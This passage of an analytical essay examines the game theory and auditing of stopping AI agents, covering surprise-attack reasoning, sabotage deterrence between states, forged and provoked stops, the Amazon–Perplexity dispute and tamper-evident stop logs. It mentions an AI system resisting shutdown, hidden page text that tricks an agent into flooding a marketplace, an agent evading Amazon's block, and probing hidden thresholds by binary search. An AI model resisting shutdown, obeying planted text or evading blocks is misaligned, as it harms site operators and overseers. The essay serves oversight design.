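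The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he imagines going downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Schelling compares the loss from attacking wrongly with the loss from waiting wrongly. In the example above, A loses 1 unit by striking a company that would have refrained (it gets 2 instead of 3) and 2 units by waiting when the company strikes (it gets −5 instead of −3). A should therefore refrain as long as the odds of an attack are below 1 to 2, a probability of one third.

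Schelling found that worrying about the other side's worries doesn't make a small fear grow if both sides calculate and each knows how likely the other is to strike by accident or irrationally. If that chance is 20% for each company, refraining is worth 1.4 and striking is worth 1, so neither strikes on purpose and each knows that the other won't. At 40%, striking is slightly better, so both strike.

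But warning systems can produce the spiral. When one side seems more dangerous, the other may make its alarms more sensitive, which makes a strike based on a false alarm more likely. Suppose each company starts with a 5% chance of striking by mistake and adds half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Both chances end up at 10%. If each company adds 0.9 points instead, the chances rise towards 50%, and once they pass one third, both companies have reason to strike deliberately.

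A third party could also start the conflict. Schelling cites Arthur Lee Burns's work on an outsider who provokes a war through an act whose author is unclear. Software makes this easier because an attacker can work from a hijacked computer that belongs to one of the rivals.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a highly capable AI system and the people who may shut it down. It finds one equilibrium in which neither side attacks and another in which both sides do. An AI system that expects to lose its ability to act has more reason to resist, and signs of resistance give people more reason to shut it down.

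### Making it safer to wait

Requiring a notice period before an order to disable takes effect would remove the advantage of surprise, because the target could strike back before it lost its systems. A company that struck first would then get −3 whatever its rival had planned. A company that refrained would get 3 if its rival also refrained, and −3 otherwise, so refraining would be better if it saw any chance that its rival would do the same. But a notice period would also protect systems that are doing real harm. An order that required an hour's notice would take effect too late to stop a ten-minute attack.

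Perez suggests delaying the irreversible part of an agent's action. A bank could hold a large transfer before settling it, and a storage company could keep deleted files recoverable. Potential victims would then have less reason to disable the agent early, because they could still prevent or undo the worst of the damage.

Making stops reversible has a less certain effect. Suppose quick restoration cuts a system's loss from 5 to 2 when it refrains and is disabled, and from 3 to 1 when both systems strike. The confidence needed to refrain then falls from two thirds to one half. But reversibility can make an unprovoked strike more attractive, because the striker has less damage to answer for. If the payoff from disabling a restrained rival rose from 2 to 2.5, the required confidence would return to two thirds. Reversible stops therefore work best alongside a penalty for striking without cause.

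If a neutral party held the power to disable either company, neither would need that power itself. Even if the neutral party wrongly disabled each company 5% of the time, each would get 2.6 on average (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 5), compared with −3 if both struck. For this to work, the companies would have to trust the neutral party and give up their own means of attack. Otherwise they would still be playing the original game.

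Two companies that can't agree on a neutral party to hold the authority could require that both approve any stop. Schelling describes two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they can't do business together. Requiring both approvals prevents either company from disabling the other's system on its own, but it also lets a company veto a justified stop of its own system.

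### Rivals with no common authority

Rival states have no shared operator and often no law that either can enforce. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that such states rely on deterrence. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that bid aggressively for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for threats of sabotage to work, states need clear limits that rivals can monitor, such as a ban on training models with a certain level of hacking ability. They also need the means and the will to carry out the threats. AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so secure that rival states couldn't observe and sabotage them.

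In favour of the proposal, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. It also warns that if AI projects became resistant to sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there is no obvious point at which a rival's progress justifies an attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might act on ambiguous evidence. This objection is serious because published triggers let aircraft and exchanges stop others quickly without arguing about blame.

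The comparison with nuclear weapons also has a gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike. If the strike succeeds with probability *π*, costs *I* to attempt and brings destruction *D* when it fails, the prize must exceed

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

With *I* at 10 and *D* at 100, the prize must exceed 120 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and 1,000 if the chance is one in ten. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore discourage one by making it less likely to succeed. The paper argues that the race to build AI as capable as people lacks this restraint, because the winner would be too dominant for the loser to retaliate. This is a strong assumption, but leaders who believed it would have a reason to strike early even if it were false.

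A state can reduce this danger without its rival's agreement by making its own systems harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends greater resilience for the US, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Schelling observed that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving. In the game above, if a side could limit its loss from being struck first to 3 units, it would lose no more by waiting than by striking back, and it would have no reason to strike first out of fear. It should also want its rival to be resilient, because a rival that can survive an attack has less reason to panic.

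Companies whose agents meet on the open internet face a milder version of this problem. They have courts, but may not know whose agent is attacking them or which country's law applies until the damage is done. They can always disconnect an agent from their own systems and restore their data from backups. Interfering with someone else's system is much harder to justify, because nobody can promptly review the decision or hold whoever made it liable for a mistake. Nothing then corrects the bias that leads a victim to act at 4%.

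## How the power can be abused and how its use could be audited

A victim who disables an agent too readily may sincerely believe that it is dangerous. Other people order stops in bad faith, to take over an agent or hurt a competitor, and some companies keep a harmful system running because stopping it would cost them money. These abuses leave different traces, so exposing them takes different records and rules:

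| Abuse | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged authority | A stranger poses as an agent's owner and orders it to shut down | A signed order, with a copy to the person named as its sender |
| A stop aimed at a rival | A marketplace suspends agents that compete with its own | A comparison of how it treats its own agents and rivals' agents that behave the same way |
| Provocation | A seller tricks a competitor's agent into breaking a marketplace's limits | A record of what the agent received before it broke them |
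| Refusal to stop | A company ignores warnings about its own system | A log of warnings, with the name of whoever decided to continue |

### Forged orders

A digital signature would stop a crude forgery, such as the copied display name that led the agent Ash to shut down, but a sender with a valid key may still lack the right to give the order. Similarly, Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

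Software that receives stop orders needs a register of who may order what. For example, a city's fire department might send driverless-taxi companies a signed order to clear streets in a neighbouring city. The signature is valid, but the register shows that the department's authority ends at its own city limits, so the companies can refuse.

A thief who had stolen the department's key could still clear streets within the city. To catch this, the companies could send the department a copy of every order through a separate channel. If the thief sends an order at 3:00 and the duty officer sees the copy at 3:02, the officer can cancel the order and revoke the key. An auditor could later compare the orders with the department's record of fires, which would also expose an official who misused a valid key.

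### Provoked stops

If a marketplace suspends agents automatically, the agents' competitors have a reason to trigger suspensions. For example, a seller could hide text on its product page that tells visiting agents to reload the page 500 times. If a competitor's purchasing agent obeys, the marketplace suspends it for flooding the site with requests.

The marketplace's log shows only the flood. The agent's log shows the text that caused it, but the agent's principal could have invented that text as an excuse. If the company that hosts the page has kept old versions, those versions show whether the text was there and when the seller added it.

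The marketplace was still right to suspend the agent, since the flood could have brought the site down no matter who caused it. The seller should pay for the loss, and the suspension shouldn't count against the agent's principal. Keeping suspensions short also makes provocation less attractive, because a seller has little reason to risk expulsion just to remove a competitor for ten minutes.

### Refusals to stop

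A refusal to stop a system is hard to detect because it doesn't appear in a list of stops. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's staff advised that a suspicious test could continue. An auditor who examined only the company's stops would have missed that advice.

A company can make refusals to pause a system visible by making pausing the default. Once a warning passes a preset level, the system pauses unless a named person signs a decision to continue, gives a reason and sets a time for the next review. Auditors can then examine the signed decisions.

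A company could shorten the list of alerts an auditor sees by making its monitor less sensitive or by not classing warnings as alerts. For example, a log of official alerts would have omitted the system emails that preceded Knight Capital's losses. An auditor therefore also needs the history of the monitor's settings and access to ordinary system messages.

Some companies may say they had no way to stop the system. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it. Regular drills with recorded results would show whether a company had met that duty.

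### Amazon and Perplexity

Stops aimed at rivals are hard to identify because a company can have a real safety concern and a commercial motive at once. Amazon may have both in its dispute with Perplexity, an AI start-up whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user.

According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), Perplexity's agent takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store.

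*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), by Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's account of what followed. In August 2025, Amazon discovered that Comet's agent was identifying itself in Amazon's store as Google's Chrome browser. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string, and Amazon wanted Comet's to reveal when the agent was active. Perplexity refused. According to PPC Land, Amazon's complaint says that Amazon blocked the agent from customers' accounts on August 19 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to get around the block.

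Amazon didn't need permission to block Perplexity's agent on its own servers. When the block failed, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the main US anti-hacking law and a similar Californian law, asking the court to order Perplexity to keep the agent out. The two companies disagreed about security, consent and competition.

On security, Kaba cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet's agent to steal data and that the agent had fallen for phishing emails. He argued that Perplexity made these risks harder to manage by disguising the agent. Perplexity replied that Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce the problems and that the company had dealt with any such risks. The appeals judges called Amazon's argument weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

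On consent, Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use, which customers accept and which require AI agents to identify themselves. Perplexity argued that customers may choose who helps them shop, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* quotes it as accusing Amazon of denying people's "right to hire labor". In court, Perplexity compared Comet to Safari, arguing that a customer who shops with Apple's browser doesn't give Apple access to Amazon. Amazon answered that Safari passively displays pages, whereas Comet's agent acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Perplexity also argued that any access it did have was lawful because account holders had authorised it, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*.

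Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon did launch its own AI agents in 2025. Kaba had argued that Comet's agent served customers badly because it might miss the best price and didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. These are real disadvantages, but customers can weigh them for themselves, so a warning would be easier to justify than a ban.

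### The rulings

The trial judge thought the case was close but ruled for Amazon in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court suspended the order before it took effect. The court overturned the order on August 4, concluding that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. The judges added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity get in.

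Amazon lost a court order against Perplexity, but the ruling is narrow. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions on other grounds, and whether a company with more control over an agent would itself count as accessing the site. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate access to its store through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026), but on September 10 the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Most recently, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the accusation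 concerns how Comet works, it could matter a great deal, because the judges limited their ruling to the facts in front of them.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and that it had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

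### Testing for bias against rivals

Amazon could be blocking every outside agent to enforce a uniform security policy or to reserve AI shopping for its own products. To tell which, an auditor would need to know whether Amazon's own agents meet the conditions it sets for others, and whether it would admit a rival's agent that met them.

An auditor could test whether a company unfairly blocks rivals' agents by using pairs of test agents that behave identically but carry different companies' names. Suppose a shop blocks 45 of 50 agents with a rival's name and 5 of 50 with its own. The agents' behaviour can't explain the difference. The shop might have a good reason for it, such as the rival's record of leaking data, but it would have to produce the evidence.

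Such a test works only with agents that identify themselves. Perplexity declined to label its agent, which made it harder to find out how Amazon would treat an agent that complied. But the label would also have made the agent easy to block. Amazon's demand for identification is reasonable, and it would be more convincing if Amazon also published the conditions under which an identified agent may stay.

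### Published and hidden triggers

Anyone can check whether an agent identifies itself. But Kaba's letter also demanded that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decided about agents in its store, and it gave no criteria for those decisions. A company that knows only part of an operator's rule can't tell whether the operator applied it fairly.

Publishing the whole rule makes it easier to exploit, so Reid and colleagues recommend hiding some triggers. If a threshold is published, agents can stay just below it, and a saboteur knows exactly how far to push someone else's agent to make it cross the threshold.

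An agent may be able to find a hidden threshold quickly by testing it. Suppose a marketplace slows down any agent that sends too many requests. An agent can try a rate in the middle of the possible range, see whether the marketplace slows it down, rule out half the range and repeat. It needs ten attempts to find a limit between 1 and 1,024 requests a minute. The marketplace can make this harder by changing the limit at random, but then honest firms can't plan around it either.

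Hidden triggers also let an operator lower the limit to catch a rival and claim afterwards that the limit was always that low. A technique called a cryptographic commitment can prevent this:

1. On Monday, the marketplace chooses a limit of 83 requests a minute and adds a long random number to it.
2. It runs both through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint or find different data that produces the same one.
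3. It publishes the fingerprint but keeps the limit and the random number secret.
4. The following Monday, it reveals both and sets a new limit. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the old limit was 83.

Without the random number, a firm could compute the fingerprint of every plausible limit and see which one matched. The marketplace must also publish only one fingerprint a week, or it could prepare several and reveal whichever suited it.

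The commitment proves which limit the marketplace chose, but not that the limit was sensible or that the marketplace applied it to everyone. An auditor would still have to search the logs for agents that exceeded 83 requests and were allowed to continue. Because of these gaps, hidden triggers are easier to accept for brief slowdowns than for disabling an agent. A principal whose agent is stopped for a long time has more to lose and a stronger claim to know the rule beforehand.

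### What a stop record should contain

None of the binding stop requirements that Perez found fully specifies what to preserve after a stop. An auditor would need at least seven entries, and the public record of Google's suspension of Railway's account fills them unevenly:

| Entry | What it should contain | The Railway suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the stop | A named person, or a program and whoever is responsible for it | An automated action at Google |
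| Authority | The law, contract term or published rule | Presumably Google's contract |
| Evidence | The data, the trigger and the monitor's output at the time | No reason made public in early coverage |
| Scope | Every system or account that the stop covered | Railway's production account, and other customers' accounts |
| Duration | Start, end and any expiry date | Access back within minutes of the ticket, full service the next morning |
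| Effects on others | Losses to people outside the dispute | Railway's customers couldn't reach their services |
| Restoration | Who lifted the stop, and on what evidence | Google, after an emergency ticket |

The record should preserve the evidence as it stood when someone ordered the stop, so that reviewers don't judge the decision by what they learned later. Rerunning the monitor months afterwards is a poor substitute, because its developer may have changed the underlying model.

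Effects on others take longer to establish, so the operator should add them as new entries and leave the original record unchanged. The operator should treat the evidence for restoring the system as carefully as the evidence for stopping it.

### Signatures and tamper-evident logs

If the person who orders a stop signs the record, nobody can alter it later without invalidating the signature, and the signer can't easily deny having made it. But the signature doesn't prove that the record is true. An operator could sign a record stating that a rival's agent sent 5,000 requests when it sent 50. Someone with a stolen key could also sign as the operator.

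Signatures also don't prevent an operator from deleting a record or replacing it with a new one. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by linking the records. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

*h*(*n*) = hash(entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1))

If the operator changes entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The operator could recompute them all to hide the change, so it must regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company. Suppose an auditor received the fingerprint of entry 100 on Friday. If the operator rewrites entry 40 on Saturday, the new fingerprint of entry 100 won't match the auditor's copy. The operator can still change entries after 100 undetected until it sends the next fingerprint.

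Neither method reveals a stop that the operator never recorded. One remedy is to let the stop go ahead, store the record on the machine that carried it out, and raise an alarm until the log has a copy. This is safer than making every stop wait for the log to confirm an entry, since a broken log could then block an urgent stop. Complaints from principals whose agents stopped without explanation provide another check.

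### Joining logs from several organisations

When one company orders a stop to an agent that another company hosts, the records are spread across several companies. The company that orders the stop knows the reason, the host knows when the program ended, and other companies know whether the agent's activity continued. If every order carries a unique number and each company copies that number into its own log, an auditor can match the records.

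Differences between companies' clocks can mislead an auditor about whether a stop worked. Suppose the host's log shows that an agent's program ended at 10:00:02, and another company's log shows a request from the agent at 10:00:04. If the two clocks may differ by up to three seconds, the request could have come first, so the logs don't prove that the agent survived the stop. Companies therefore have to synchronise their clocks and record how large the remaining error could be.

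Some incidents have no shared order number. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, could have compared fingerprints of the access keys in their logs and discovered sooner that they were investigating the same attack. A match would have shown that both had seen the same key, without either company disclosing its other keys. Sharing fingerprints is safe for long random keys but not for ordinary passwords, because an outsider could compute the fingerprints of common passwords and look for matches.

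Combining companies' logs establishes the order of events more reliably than their cause. A company may leave out embarrassing entries, and two logs may agree only because both contain the same mistaken report. Sharing logs can also expose customers' data and business secrets. The consolidated audit trail of US share trading became controversial partly because of such concerns. Usually, each company only needs to share the entries about one incident with an auditor and keep the rest in a log that it can't change without being detected.

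### Estimating how many stops were unjustified

An auditor can rarely examine every stop in detail. Suppose an operator stopped agents 1,000 times in a year. The auditor picks 100 of these stops at random and finds that 30 were unjustified. The best estimate for the whole year is 30%, or 300 stops. If *p* is the share in the sample and *n* is the sample size, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09

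The true share therefore probably lies between 21% and 39%. The margin shrinks slightly, to about 8.5 points, if the calculation accounts for the sample covering a tenth of all the stops. The auditor must choose the sample, because an operator could pick the 100 cases that reflect best on it, which would make the margin meaningless.

A stop should count as "unjustified" if the evidence at the time didn't meet the standard for a stop. A false stop can be justified, since an operator that follows the 20% rule perfectly will still disable many harmless agents. An auditor who counted all of these as errors would push the operator towards waiting too long.

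The overall figure can also conceal bias. Suppose 20 of the 100 sampled stops were of rivals' agents, and 14 of those (70%) were unjustified, compared with 16 of the other 80 (20%). With only 20 cases, the margin of error for rivals' agents is about 20 percentage points, but chance is still unlikely to explain so wide a gap. An auditor who suspected such bias would examine more of the stops of rivals' agents.

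The margin of error covers only random sampling error, not mistakes by the reviewers. If reviewers recognised every unjustified stop but also condemned a tenth of the justified ones, and so judged 30% of stops unjustified, the true share would be about 22%. Reviewers may also disagree, as the two language models in Perez's study of AI incidents often did. At least two reviewers should therefore judge the same cases independently, so the auditor can report how often they disagree.

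### Missed stops and averted harm

An auditor who examines only the 1,000 stops can't learn about cases where an agent should have been stopped but wasn't. An operator could get a perfect score by stopping one obviously dangerous agent a year and ignoring every other dangerous one.

To estimate missed stops, the auditor must sample cases that the operator left alone. Suppose there were 100,000 such cases, and a random sample of 1,000 includes two in which the agent went on to do harm that a stop would have prevented. The estimate would be about 200 missed stops, but with only two found, the true number could be from about 24 to 720. Even if the sample contained none, there could have been as many as 300. The auditor can narrow the range by sampling more cases from groups where harm is more likely, such as warnings that staff dismissed, and weighting each group by its true size.

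Estimating how much harm the stops prevented is harder, because nobody can observe what a stopped agent would have done. Replaying the task in a closed test environment gives some idea, but the agent may behave differently there, and the test doesn't show how other people would have reacted.

Borderline cases offer a better comparison. Suppose a marketplace pauses any agent with a risk score of 80 or more, and agents that scored 78 or 79 caused an average of $400 of damage each. Agents that scored 80 or 81 would probably have caused about the same, so pausing 50 of them averted roughly $20,000. This comparison is little help in estimating the damage averted by pausing agents that scored 99. It also fails if principals know the threshold, because those with something to hide will keep their agents at 79, and the groups just above and below the threshold will no longer be alike. Hiding the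 threshold makes this harder, an advantage that critics of hidden triggers may overlook.

### Auditors

Neither the party that ordered a stop nor the principal of the stopped system should audit the stop. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, since the operator can hire someone else next year. A marketplace could instead charge every participant a small fee and let a regulator assign the auditor.

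The auditor also needs access to both sides' records. METR could correct Hugging Face's account of what OpenAI's agents were trying to do because it had access to the agents' reasoning. Perez proposes giving authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence a stop depends on. An auditor with such access could also check hidden triggers and confidential data without publishing them.

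### Appeals

The appeal in the Amazon case corrected an order that rested on weak evidence of harm, but it took about five months. That is much too slow for an agent that misses a sale during an hour's pause. Appeals against short stops should go to someone at the venue who can answer within minutes, and an independent body should review longer stops within hours or days. People whose requests for a stop were refused should also be able to appeal, or the process won't correct wrongful refusals.

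Whether the stop remains in force during an appeal can matter more than the final decision. Perplexity's agent could keep shopping while the judges considered the case, whereas a company that challenged an order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would have to obey it in the meantime. Both arrangements make sense in their settings, because the disputed harm to Amazon was mostly a worse shopping experience, which would not become irreparable in a few more months, while an agent that has escaped its developer's control could do permanent damage within an hour.

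### Compensation

Courts can require a party that requests an order to post a bond, money that compensates the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. Perplexity asked for a bond of $1 billion, based on its market value. According to PPC Land, the trial court refused because it had too little information to estimate the losses from keeping Comet out of Amazon accounts. US courts generally limit compensation for a wrongful injunction to the amount of the bond, so if the order had taken effect, Perplexity might have recovered nothing after winning its appeal. A record of the tasks that a stop interrupted, and of what each was worth, would give a court a basis for estimating the losses.

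Audits can't replace individual claims. In the earlier example, a stopper that pays the full loss of 20 units for each harmless agent it disables will act only above the correct threshold of 20%. If it pays only when an auditor reviews the case, and the auditor reviews one stop in ten, it expects to pay 2 units for each one. Its threshold then falls to 6/102, or about 6%, almost as low as with no liability.

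Charging ten times the loss in each reviewed case would restore the threshold, but it would make payments depend heavily on luck. The auditor could instead estimate the total loss from the sample and charge the operator for all of it. The money would go into a fund, and anyone with a recorded loss could claim from it, including those, such as Railway's customers, who had no contract with the company that ordered the stop.
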